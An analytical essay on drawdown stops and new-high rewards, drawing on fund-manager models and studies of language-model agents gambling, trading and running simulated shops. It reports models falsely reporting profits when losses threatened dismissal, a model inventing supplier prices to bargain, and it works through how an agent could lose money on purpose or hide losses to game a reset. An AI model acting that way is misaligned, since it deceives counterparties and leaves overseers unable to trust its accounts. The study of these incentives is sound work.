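The reward for new highs has a precedent in video games. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) invited teams to train agents on levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and tested the agents on levels they hadn't seen. The standard reward followed the character's horizontal position, so agents gained points for moving right and lost them for moving left. This discouraged agents from going back, even where the way forward required it.

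OpenAI's own agents used an adjusted reward that gave credit only when the character got further right than before. Suppose the character moves right 50, back 10 and then right 20. The standard reward is 50, then −10, then 20, while the adjusted reward is 50, then 0, then 10. Both add up to 60, but the adjusted reward doesn't punish the agent when it turns back. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), the technical report on the benchmark, cautions that the adjusted reward still gives the agent no information about when or how to go back.

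The contest doesn't show how much the adjustment helped, because the winning team made several changes at once to the method behind OpenAI's strongest agent, including an extra reward for reaching new screens. The team scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, the best of the 229 teams that entered, compared with 4,070 for OpenAI's agent.

A game character that goes back loses only time, but an account that falls from 100 to 80 has less money to reach the next high with. Over a long run, losses therefore reduce what an agent can earn from a reward for new highs, which is why the manager in Panageas and Westerfield's model doesn't bet without limit. An agent trained on short runs is more like a manager with one year left, for whom the ±15 bet is attractive.

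## Language-model agents after losses and falls from a peak

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can run trading accounts. A developer writes a prompt that describes the account and the market, and the model replies with an order. The models in the following studies were not trained with a drawdown penalty, so any response to a loss or a past peak probably comes from the human writing in their training data, the prompt, or limits in the surrounding software.

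Small language models from 2024 and 2025 often kept gambling after losses when they could choose their own stakes. Agents that traded at live market prices in 2026 showed little sign of this, but users and developers had set much of the agents' risk in advance.

### Buying and selling at a new high

*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market with 1,000 traders, most of which followed fixed rules. For up to five of the traders, Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to buy or sell, while rules set the price and the number of shares. Each prompt listed the model's cash, shares and unrealized gain, the current share price, and the highest and lowest prices so far.

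In one run with five language-model traders, the model placed 291 sell orders and 102 buy orders when the share was at a new all-time high, so 74% of its orders were to sell. At all other prices, 48% of its orders were to sell. Private investors also sell more readily above a past peak.

The prompt could explain part of this, because it instructed the model to keep its portfolio balanced and to sell if it held a lot of stock. A new high makes the shares a larger part of the portfolio, so a model following these instructions would sell more often at new highs. The model also had to buy or sell each time, whereas a real investor can choose not to trade.

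The researchers then gave three models single decisions. In each case the model had bought ten shares at 300 and held 30,000 in cash. The price had since moved, and in half the cases it had moved further and then come partway back. For example, a share now at 360 was either at its highest price ever or had fallen back from 432. The table shows how often two of the models bought in 100 trials, and in the rest they sold.

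| Holder's position | Share price | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | at a new high | 3 | 14 |
| Gain | below its high | 15 | 13 |
| Loss | at a new low | 90 | 93 |
| Loss | above its low | 87 | 80 |

GPT-4o bought in 3 trials at a new high and in 15 after a fall from the peak, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Llama also bought more often after a fall, but Qwen-2.5 did not change. The instruction to balance the portfolio can't explain GPT-4o's response, because the cash and the number of shares were the same in both situations. The shares also made up at most about 14% of the account, so there was little reason to sell for balance.

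The purchase price affected GPT-4o's choices far more than the peak did. The model bought in at most 15 trials when it had a gain and in at least 87 when it had a loss. Among the Barclays customers, a gain since purchase also affected selling more than passing the past peak did, but only about twice as much.

These answers may not show how a model would trade if someone simply asked it to make money. The prompt told it to behave as an investor and to explain its emotions in detail, which encourages it to imitate human traders. Like private investors, the model may also buy after a fall because it expects a recovery, not because it is more willing to take risks.

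Hashimoto and colleagues also report that the language-model traders affected the simulated market as a whole. In real Japanese shares, a price close to the all-time high tended to precede lower returns, and the simulation reproduced this pattern once it included the model traders. But with five model traders, the average coefficient was −0.13 and its standard deviation across five runs was 0.19, so the evidence for an effect on the market is less convincing than the evidence for an effect on a single trader's orders.

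Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found a similar response to the purchase price in simulated markets that used 14 different models. The traders were more likely to sell when the price was above the average they had paid, even after the researchers allowed for the traders' own price forecasts. But selling was often sensible, because the share had a constant underlying value of 14 and the researchers also set 14 as the purchase price of each trader's starting shares. A price above that purchase price was therefore also above the share's value.

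### A slot machine with a choice of stake

In a market, a model's decision to hold a losing investment may reflect a forecast that the price will recover. A game with known odds removes much of that ambiguity. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine, with $100 at the start of each game. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the model lost an average of 10 cents for every dollar it bet. The model could stop at any time, and the best decision was to stop immediately.

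Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose a stake between $5 and $100.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stakes | Bankrupt, free stakes | Total bet per game, fixed | Total bet per game, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $26 | $82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $58 | $177 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $51 | $483 |
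| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $90 | $570 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $38 | $182 |

All six models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their stakes than when the stake was fixed. This is partly because a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to lose $100, and the fixed-stake games lasted only two to nine rounds on average. But the models also bet much more in total when they could choose the stake. Llama bet $570 per game and lost about $60, close to the 10% loss that the odds imply.

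The results depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers added up to five elements to the prompt: an invitation to set a target, an instruction to maximize the reward, a hint of a hidden pattern, the size of the payout and the chance of winning. In the four models for which they report this comparison, the bankruptcy rate with free stakes rose from 11.5% with none of these elements to 59.0% with all five. Among prompts with the same number of elements, those that gave both the payout and the chance of winning led to fewer bankruptcies, by about five to eight percentage points, so stating the odds didn't cause the increase.

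### What the 58% rise measures

Lee and colleagues measured each bet as a share of the balance and compared that share before and after a loss. After a single loss, the share rose by an average of 58% with free stakes and 10% with fixed stakes. This looks like loss chasing, which means betting more, or continuing to bet, to win back losses, although the share can also rise when the bet stays the same, because a loss shrinks the balance.

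A $10 bet is 10% of a $100 balance. If the bet loses, another $10 bet is 11.1% of the remaining $90, so the share of the balance being bet has risen by 11%. The 10% figure for fixed stakes therefore results from the smaller balance.

When a model loses and then repeats the same bet, it stakes a larger share of its remaining balance, and this increase is greater for larger bets. A model that bets $30 out of $100, loses, and bets another $30 out of the remaining $70 has raised its share from 30% to 43%, a relative increase of 43%. With free stakes, the models bet very roughly 30% of their balance, about 19 percentage points more than with fixed stakes. Repeating the same bet could therefore explain a large part of the 58%.

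The averaging method also raises the figure, because the researchers counted every fall in the share as zero. Suppose a model bets $10 or $20 at random each round, whatever happened before. A quarter of the time it moves from $10 to $20, a rise of 100%, while moves from $20 to $10 count as zero. If the balance didn't change, the average rise would be 25%. In the experiment, the share rose by 28% after a win with free stakes, even though repeating the same bet after a win would lower it.

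Some of the 58% probably comes from larger bets after losses, but the figure doesn't show how much. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that part of it is mechanical and treat it as a measure of exposure to risk, not only of larger bets.

The researchers also searched the models' replies for phrases such as "recover" and "win back". In five of the six models, these phrases were 5 to 18 percentage points more common after losses when the models could choose their stakes. But a matching phrase could be part of a plan to recover losses or a warning against trying. In one published example, GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to raise its bet to recover losses faster, then warns that doing so could use up its money.

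### Continuing to bet after a loss

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues increased in steps how much control Llama 3.1 8B had over its stake, again starting each game with $100.

| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bets again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
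| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Llama went bankrupt much more often when it could change its stake after each result. Its average bet was smaller than in the first two versions of the game, but it kept playing and so bet more in total. It bet about $490 per game when it could revise the stake every round, up to $70, compared with about $70 when it named the stake once.

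The comparison with the fixed $70 stake exaggerates the difference. A model that loses its first $70 has $30 left, and the rules then make it bet all $30 or stop. A model that can choose each stake can continue with $5, which is much easier to accept. The version in which the model names its stake once is a fairer comparison, because a model that has lost a typical bet of $36.60 can still afford another. Even in that version, the model stopped after its first loss more than half the time.

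Gemma 2 9B responded in the same direction but much less strongly. In a separate comparison, its bankruptcy rate rose from 1% with fixed stakes to 15% when it could change them, while Llama's rose from 6% to 82%. The researchers then told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping immediately was best. After this warning, the bankruptcy rate with variable stakes fell to 0% for Gemma and from 32% to 2% for Gemini, but Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games.

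### Ceilings on each bet

Lee and colleagues tested four limits on the size of each bet with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the prompt with all five additions. In one set of games the model had to bet the maximum if it bet at all, and in the other it could bet any amount up to the maximum. The table shows the average bankruptcy rate across the three models.

| Maximum bet | Bankrupt when every bet is the maximum | Bankrupt when the model chooses |
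|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% |

In games where the models chose their own stakes, a $10 ceiling on each bet kept bankruptcies low, but with a ceiling of $50 or $70 the models went bankrupt more than half the time. The low ceiling worked by slowing losses and had little effect on whether the models kept betting. At every ceiling, all three models bet again after their first loss in at least 94% of these games that included a loss.

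Having to bet the maximum sometimes discouraged the models from playing. When every bet had to be $70, GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of games and never bet again after losing its first bet. This helps to explain why the fixed $70 stake led to fewer bankruptcies than the fixed $50 stake. Gemini's results are easier to compare because it played every game, whether $70 was the required bet or only the maximum. It went bankrupt in 20% of games when it had to bet $70 and in 62% when it could choose the amount, even though it then bet less on average.

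The prompt mattered here too. With the plain prompt, neither GPT model went bankrupt at any ceiling, whether or not it could choose its stakes.

### Targets that move upward

The invitation to set a target had the clearest effect in a second game. In each round, the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles. The safest and riskiest lost the same amount on average. In the version for the two open models, for example, the safest paid 1.8 times the stake half the time and the riskiest paid nine times the stake one time in ten.

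When the prompt invited the models to set a target, they went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% otherwise, and chose the riskiest gamble more often. An instruction to maximize the reward had no such effect by itself. Most of the increase in bankruptcies came from the four closed models, whose bankruptcy rate rose by 24.5 percentage points. The rate for the two open models rose by only 2 points, which could be chance.

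A model can reach a target above its balance only by gambling, so a higher bankruptcy rate is unsurprising. If the target had equaled the starting balance, the model could have left at once. The models also often raised their targets during play, which is more striking. They did so in nearly half of the games with a target prompt, or in 25% to 37% of games counting only targets that the model stated outright.

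In one game, GPT-4o-mini had doubled its starting $100 to $200 and set a new target of at least $500. This target moved up with success, much as a peak does, and left the model with a new shortfall. In another game, Claude 3.5 Haiku had fallen to $66 and aimed to get back to at least $100, a target that works like a break-even point. Unlike managers with a high-water mark, the models set these targets themselves.

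### Live trading with preset leverage

In live trading, users and developers usually make some of these choices for the model. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of agents built by their company, DX Research Group (DXRG). In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded crypto tokens for 21 days in February and March 2026. In the second, about 100 agents at a time traded perpetuals, contracts that track an asset's price and have no expiry date, from June to August. Most of these agents used simulated money at live prices.

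The leverage results come from the second fleet. An agent with a leverage of 5 controlled $500 of an asset for every $100 it put up. Users chose a risk setting from 1 to 5, and each step up raised leverage by 0.425, for a total increase of 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. When users named a leverage in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely.

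Recent profit or loss had no comparable effect on leverage. This is good evidence against large increases in leverage after losses, but Barton and colleagues give no figure for the effect, so there could still be a small one. Leverage also measures only part of the risk, because an agent can keep its leverage at 5 and still put twice as much of its money into the next trade. The median position varied with market conditions, from $3,500 in the calmest markets to $5,000 in the most volatile, while median leverage stayed at 5.

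The agents' settings also largely determined which of them had the worst losses. The exchange, or its simulation, forcibly closes a leveraged position when losses have used up most of the money behind it. Agents with a momentum strategy, which follows recent price moves, and the highest trading-frequency setting accounted for 128 of the 205 forced closures but held only about 11% of the positions.

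Asking the model to consider the danger did not fix this. In 45% of new trades, the agent stated how far the price would have to move before a forced closure, but it chose the same position size as in other trades. The trades with such a statement ended in forced closure 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. In the slot-machine games, a warning did reduce bankruptcies, probably because the model still controlled the decision that mattered. In the live fleet, the user's setting had already largely determined the leverage.

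Preset limits help only if the software enforces them. In the first fleet, the trading-activity setting held even when a user's written instructions called for more trades, but in the second fleet written instructions often overrode the equivalent setting. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatic orders to close each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position. About 60% of that improvement would have come from avoiding forced closures. But in one two-day period, a technical fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

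### Stop distances after a loss

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, directly examined what agents did after losses. Their company, Hygentra, sells AI trading services and studied four of its own agents, so it had an interest in showing they were disciplined. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026. About 82% were simulated at live prices, and the rest involved real orders.

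For each position, the model set a stop, the loss at which the software would close the position. A wider stop allows a larger loss. The table shows the median stop, as a percentage of the entry price, grouped by how the agent's previous trades had ended.

| Agent's strategy | After a win | After one loss | After two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Trend-following | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
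| Breakout | 1.25% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Momentum | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

None of the agents typically widened its stop after losing. The agents could look up the results of earlier trades, and their prompts included instructions to use that record, so a lack of information alone doesn't explain this. But people had written the strategy and risk rules into those prompts, and most of the stops barely changed under any conditions. The results are stronger evidence that the agents followed their instructions than evidence of what the models would have done with more freedom.

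The amount at risk also depends on position size. A 1% stop risks $100 on a $10,000 position and $200 on a $20,000 position. Position size was missing from about 89% of Hygentra's records, so an agent could have doubled its bets after every loss without changing anything in the table.

Naja and colleagues also conclude that the agents did not trade more often after losing. They compared the share of trades that followed a loss with the agent's overall loss rate, and the two agreed to within 0.3 percentage points. But this agreement is mostly a result of how the test is constructed. If an agent holds one position at a time, every finished trade except the last is followed by exactly one trade, so the two figures will nearly match even if the agent waits a week after each win and a minute after each loss. Hygentra's agents could hold several positions at once, so the test could detect some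 bursts of trading, but the waiting time between trades would have been a much better measure.

The preset limit of five open positions held in 23 of 24 runs. In the other run, an agent reached seven positions and stayed above the limit for 28 days. The stops also generally worked, with 97.5% of total losses falling within the declared amounts. However, for 13 days in August, a configuration change prevented the software from carrying out any stops. An agent can therefore respond to losses as its designers intended and still lose its protection because of a fault elsewhere.

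### Why the games and the markets differ

The best-supported explanation for the difference is that some agents had more freedom to choose their stakes. Llama rarely went bankrupt when it chose its stake once, but usually did when it could change the stake each round. DXRG's users set much of the leverage, and Hygentra's developers set the framework for stops, so neither record shows what those agents would do after a loss if they could choose all of their risk.

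The studies also measured different things. In the slot-machine game, the main sign of trouble was that models kept betting after a loss. By that standard almost every trading agent chases losses, because its job is to continue trading. Continuing is a mistake in a game that takes 10% of every bet on average, but a trader with a sound strategy should often continue after a losing trade. A model could therefore keep its stops and leverage stable in a market and still tend to keep playing a losing game.

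A model's age may matter, but the evidence is mixed. Ouyang and Sui found that Llama 3.1 70B produced severe price bubbles in their simulated market, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B kept prices almost exactly at the share's underlying value. A change of version can clearly alter financial behaviour, but newer models aren't necessarily more careful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the newer models in the slot-machine study, had the second-highest bankruptcy rate.

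Barton and colleagues tested more recent models by replaying 416 situations from their trading records. Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models made decisions of nearly equal quality. But when the researchers repeated the situations and required a trade, Claude changed its choice in 35% of them and the Qwen models in 90% to 95%. The researchers did not compare decisions after losses with decisions after gains. Because the models' choices varied so much, such a comparison would need many repetitions to distinguish an effect of losses from chance.

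Llama sold at highs in the simulation, but models in live markets do not reliably do so. DXRG's second fleet opened positions after price rises of more than 0.75% in an hour about 2.5 times as often as the frequency of such rises alone would predict. The agents saw lists of the biggest gainers and losers, and many followed momentum strategies. A model's inputs and its user's instructions can evidently outweigh any general tendency to sell after a rise.

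### Distance from the account's own peak

None of these studies sorts a model's decisions by how far its account is below its own peak. Hashimoto and colleagues come closest, but their prompt gives the peak of the share price. In the example where the share fell from 432 to 360, the account was only about 2% below its peak because most of it was in cash. The prompt didn't include the account's decline, so GPT-4o's extra purchases are evidence of a response to the share's peak, not the account's.

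*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports drawdown as an outcome of trading. Thirteen models each managed $100,000 in 20 large American shares from March to June 2025. Their average maximum drawdowns ranged from 11.2% to 14.9%, compared with 15.2% for buying and holding the same shares. The smaller drawdowns could reflect good risk management or just holding some cash throughout. An account with 80% in those shares and the rest in cash would have fallen by about 12%.

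Responding to the latest loss also differs from responding to drawdown. A slot-machine player who goes from $100 to $190 and then to $180 has just lost but is about 5% below the peak, while one who goes from $100 to $50 and then to $60 has just won but is 40% below it. A model that responds only to its last result would treat the first player's position as worse, and a model that responds to the peak would treat the second player's as worse.

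Lee and colleagues found signs that the balance affects betting. When they removed the part of Gemma's internal state that tracks the balance, the model bet a larger share of its money. They didn't test whether the model also tracks its past peak balance.

Their slot-machine game would suit such a test because the prompt lists the balance after every round. Suppose one game runs from $100 to $90 to $80, and another from $100 to $160 to $90 to $80. Both players end with $80 after two straight losses, the last of them $10, but the first is 20% below its peak and the second is 50% below. If the peak matters, the model's next bets should differ on average over many repetitions. The second game's $70 loss might also affect the next bet, so further games could vary the size of the earlier losses separately from the peak.

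## An agent that manages a budget under a drawdown rule

An AI agent that runs a small shop has to spend money before it can earn any, so its bank balance falls every time it restocks. If its owner stops it when the balance falls a set amount below its peak, ordinary purchases may trigger the stop as well as losses. The rule may also lead the agent to make a desperate bet, depending on how the owner rewards it and what happens after a stop.

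### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation of this kind of work. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a language model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year, at a cost of $2 a day. The model looks for suppliers online, orders by email and moves goods from storage into the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries can arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds.

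Vending-Bench has no drawdown rule. A run ends early only if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than 10 days in a row, so an agent's balance could fall from $10,000 to $50 without ending the run. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and the prompt includes a warning that unrealized profits don't count.

GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking on that page with an average of $15,515, and the tenth-place model made $7,343. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The newest scores come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Gemini 4 Carbon made $16,484, and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628.

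According to 新智元, Andon Labs blamed Fable's result partly on its reluctance to take risks. Fable placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices. This kind of caution raises a shopkeeper's cost per item, whereas a trader can usually buy half as many shares at about the same price per share.

### What agents did when money ran low

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which describes the first version of the test, gives the most detailed account of agents with falling balances, though the models tested are now long out of date. Some agents became more careful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its best run, cited "current financial constraints" and changed an order to 60 cans of Red Bull for $117.

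Other models gave up. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to stock the machine before its goods had arrived, then wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the run. It announced that it was closing the business, and when the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. By its own count, it had lost $24 and had $476 left, a drawdown of about 5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its opening balance.

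Claude 3.5 Haiku believed that a supplier had taken its money without sending the goods. It threatened the supplier with legal action every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second, while the daily fee used up its funds.

These failures came from misunderstanding the situation, not from gambling for resurrection. The models acted on beliefs about their money that could be far from the truth, and a drawdown rule can't make an agent careful if the agent has lost track of its balance. The setting also offered few long shots, so the results are weak evidence of whether the models would have taken one.

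Backlund and Petersson also varied the starting balance and daily fee for a small model, GPT-4o mini. It sold far fewer goods when it started with $100 instead of $500. Every run ended within 100 days when the daily fee was $5. But removing the fee didn't raise sales, because the model often waited for the next day.

### Larger shops and real money

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents on a measure close to drawdown. Each of 18 models completed five runs, starting each with ¥100,000 and managing up to four simulated online shops for a year. A run ended in bankruptcy after ten consecutive mornings with a negative bank balance. The table shows five of the models.

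| Model | Average year-end assets | Largest fall as share of the year's high | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 28% | 0 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 14% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 59% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 13% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 98% | 4 of 5 |

The middle column differs from the maximum drawdown because Fan and colleagues divide the fall by the highest value of the whole year, even if the account reached that value after the fall. An account that drops from ¥100,000 to ¥40,000 and later reaches ¥1 million has a maximum drawdown of 60%, but only 6% on their measure. The measure therefore understates the drawdowns of agents that lose money early and then grow.

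GPT-5.5 came third on average assets even though two of its five runs ended in bankruptcy, about ¥10,500 in debt. The other three must have averaged about ¥1.18 million. Averaging final balances therefore favours agents that take large risks, since a bankrupt run loses little more than the opening stake. But the two bankrupt runs failed on day 17, before any revenue had arrived, because GPT-5.5 had overspent at the start of the year rather than raised its risk after a loss.

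Caution also seemed to limit growth. Three models kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank in every run and finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Among the models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned the most kept the smallest cash reserves on average.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested models as merchants who carried their cash from one round of bargaining to the next and could go bankrupt. The five strongest models survived every session, while GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Models that survived more often also tended to make more money, probably because good bargaining helps with both.

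In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a real-money test in which three models invented and ran 15 businesses, all of which lost money. Each business had $1,000 and 77 hours, as Faisal reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 advertised heavily, made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203.

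A rule that closed each business once it fell 30% below its opening $1,000 would have closed at least three, which ended with losses of $503, $311 and $303. The business that lost $503 sold same-day funeral programmes and had the highest revenue of the 15, at $338. Closing it might have been right, because advertising that costs more than it brings in is a real loss. But 77 hours is too short to tell a failing business from one that is still paying to find its first customers.

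None of these results shows how an agent's choices change with its distance from the peak. As *AutoVend* (2026) notes, final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### What counts as a loss

Suppose a shop is at its peak with 1,200 in cash, and the owner will stop the agent if the shop's value falls by 30%, to 840. The agent spends 400 on goods that it expects to sell for 600. The agent is past its limit if the owner counts only the remaining 800 in cash, but at a new high of 1,400 if the owner also counts the goods at their expected sale price.

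| Value of the goods | Net worth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until sold | 800 | 33% drawdown, agent stopped |
| 200, from a quick clearance | 1,000 | 17% drawdown |
| 400, the purchase price | 1,200 | no drawdown |
| 600, the expected sales | 1,400 | new high |

The benchmarks also disagree on how to value unsold stock. Fan and colleagues leave it out of total assets, so every purchase of stock lowers the total. In their example, a ¥2,447 order brings in no cash until day 16. *CEO Arena* (2026) includes stock at its liquidation value, and the first Vending-Bench used the wholesale purchase price.

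Counting only cash discourages the agent from restocking. Counting goods at their purchase price hides bad purchases, because an agent that pays 400 for goods worth 100 shows no loss until it tries to sell them. Expected sales are the worst basis for an agent rewarded for new highs, since it could earn the reward just by buying stock. Clearance value is probably the safest basis for a stop, but the owner then has to allow a larger drawdown so that normal restocking doesn't trigger the stop.

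The agent shouldn't do its own valuations, because it may report false figures. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models acted as a company's financial manager, and the prompt warned that consecutive losses would lead to dismissal. They reported profits accurately in two good years, but all four sometimes reported a false profit in the three years of losses that followed. Agents also invent figures to help them bargain. Andon Labs describes a run in which Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged these lower prices.

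### Windfalls and running costs

Drawdown can be misleading even when net worth is measured accurately. Suppose a shop has 900, which is also its peak, and usually earns 20 a week. A festival brings in an extra 300, and the shop then loses 300 on goods that nobody wants afterward. It is back at 900 and still earns its usual 20 a week. But its peak is now 1,200, so a 30% drawdown limit stops the agent at 840 instead of 630.

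Through ordinary work, the agent would need 15 weeks to regain that peak, so it won't get there if the test ends in ten. A fund in the same position has an advantage, because with twice as much money it can usually earn about twice as much. A vending machine has a limited number of slots, so a larger bank balance doesn't raise its sales in proportion.

An agent running a shop also can't stop its losses the way an investor can by moving everything into cash. If it pays a fee of 2 a day and stops trading when its balance is 900, the balance falls to 840 in 30 days. It may therefore have a good reason to take some risk, like the retired investor who must keep spending even when their wealth is near a floor.

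### A long shot near the stop

Suppose the shop's agent has a peak of 1,200, a net worth of 900 and a stop at 840. It can choose one of two projects. The safe project adds 20. The long shot has a 10% chance of adding 600 and a 90% chance of losing 70, so it loses 3 on average. An owner who cares about average profit prefers the safe project, which earns 23 more on average.

However, the agent earns reward only for new highs, at one point per unit above the old peak. Let v be the value of its later reward if it continues, and r the value of what it expects after a stop.

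The safe project takes the shop to 920. That earns no reward now, but the agent continues, so the choice is worth v. If the long shot succeeds, the shop reaches 1,500, and the agent earns 300 and continues. If it fails, the shop falls to 830 and the owner stops the agent. The agent therefore takes the long shot if

0.1 × (300 + v) + 0.9 × r > v,

which simplifies to

v − r < 30/0.9, or about 33.

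The agent gambles when the value of continuing exceeds the value of being stopped by less than about 33 points. The distance from the peak matters because it determines the prize and how much the agent can lose before being stopped, but the same agent at 900 can prefer either project.

The calculation treats v as the same after the safe project and after a win. However, the agent would be better off at 1,500, where the next gain earns reward immediately, than at 920, where it must first gain 280. Accounting for this difference makes the long shot more attractive.

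### What the agent expects after a stop

Suppose the agent will have 20 more safe projects after this one if it continues. They would take the shop from 920 to 1,320 and earn 120 points, so v is 120. If the agent can earn nothing after a stop, r is zero. The long shot has a 0.1 chance of earning 300 points and setting a new peak of 1,500, from which the 20 safe projects would earn another 400. It is therefore worth 0.1 × (300 + 400), or 70 points, so the agent chooses the safe project.

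Now suppose the owner restarts the agent after each failure, with its budget and peak both reset to 1,000. The same 20 projects would earn 400 points after a stop, because the agent wouldn't have to make up old losses first. The long shot would then be worth 430, compared with 120 for the safe project. The agent would also gain by losing 60 on purpose, for example by overpaying a supplier. Melvin Capital's plan to reopen with a fresh high-water mark would similarly have let its manager earn performance fees without first making up old losses.

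A reset therefore acts as an outside payoff, like the new fund that a dismissed manager can start in Drechsler's model. A generous reset can remove the deterrent that the stop was meant to provide, although developers may see resets as harmless because the budget is small.

Paying the agent for staying in operation has the opposite effect. With only ten safe projects left and no reset, the agent gambles, because those projects would take the shop from 920 to 1,120 and earn the agent nothing, while the long shot is worth 50. If the agent also earned 10 points for each later project it was still there to run, the safe choice would be worth 100 and the long shot 60, so it would play safe. Future management fees make a fund manager careful in the same way if investors can close the fund.

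The payment works only if it ends with the stop. If the agent keeps earning it after a reset, the payment adds the same amount to v and r and has no effect. A payment that does end with the stop also gives the agent a reason to do as little as possible and a stronger reason to hide losses from whoever enforces the stop, so the owner needs accounts that the agent can't alter.

All of this is inferred from models of fund managers, not observed in AI agents. Neither Vending-Bench nor E-Commerce Bench varies what happens after a stop. The inference depends above all on the agent valuing what happens after a stop. In reinforcement learning, a run usually ends at the stop, and rewards from the next run don't count towards the first run's total. In that case r is zero, however many new budgets the developer provides. A reset has value to the agent if training adds up rewards across restarts, or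 if a prompt promises a new budget and the model acts on that promise.

A language model may not weigh future rewards in this way. Sonnet closed its business with 95% of its money left, which makes no sense for an agent trying to maximize its score. The example also assumes that the agent knows the odds, is indifferent to risk and can take the long shot only now. If it could wait, it would do better to complete the safe project first, because a failed long shot from 920 would leave 850, just above the stop.

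### Three other rules

An owner could change the stop, the peak or the reward. The next table gives the agent's expected total reward with 20 more safe projects. The fixed floor is 700, which is 30% below an opening budget of 1,000. The fading peak falls by 1% a week and has taken about 18 weeks to drop from 1,200 to 1,000, which also lowers the stop to 700. For simplicity, the peak then stays at 1,000. Under the last rule, the agent gains a point for each unit the shop makes and loses a point for each unit the shop loses, and the stop remains at 840.

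| Rule | Safe project | Long shot, nothing after a stop | Long shot, fresh 1,000 after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 70 | 430 |
| Fixed floor | 120 | 97 | 97 |
| Fading peak | 320 | 297 | 297 |
| Reward for gains and losses | 420 | 37 | 397 |

The fixed floor removes the temptation of a reset in this case, because a failed long shot leaves the shop at 830 and the agent has to bear the loss. The safe project is better for the agent by 23, the same as its advantage for the owner. But with only ten projects left, the agent can't regain 1,200 by ordinary work and takes the long shot under this rule too. A fixed floor of 840 wouldn't change the original decision.

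A fixed floor also does not protect past profits. If the shop grows to 3,000, the agent can lose 2,300 before it reaches 700, whereas a 30% drawdown rule would stop it after a loss of 900. The owner can raise the floor, but then has to decide which profits are lasting and which are windfalls.

If the peak fades, ordinary work starts earning reward again sooner, so the agent chooses the safe project even when it has only ten more to come. But the owner then rewards the same gain twice. The agent earned reward when the shop first grew from 1,000 to 1,200, and it earns another 200 points when the shop does so again. The agent can also wait for the peak to fade, so that the shop has less value to regain before reward resumes. A slow decline may never trigger the rule, because a shop that loses 1% a week stays level with a peak that fades at the same rate. After a year, the shop has lost 41% of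 its value, but its measured drawdown is zero.

Penalizing losses at the same rate as gains are rewarded best aligns the agent's choice with the owner's interest in average profit. The agent then takes the long shot only if being stopped is worth about 26 points more than continuing, which could happen if a fresh budget allowed larger projects. A hedge-fund manager would resist a contract like this because it would mean paying investors back after a bad year, but the owner of a program can easily subtract points from it.

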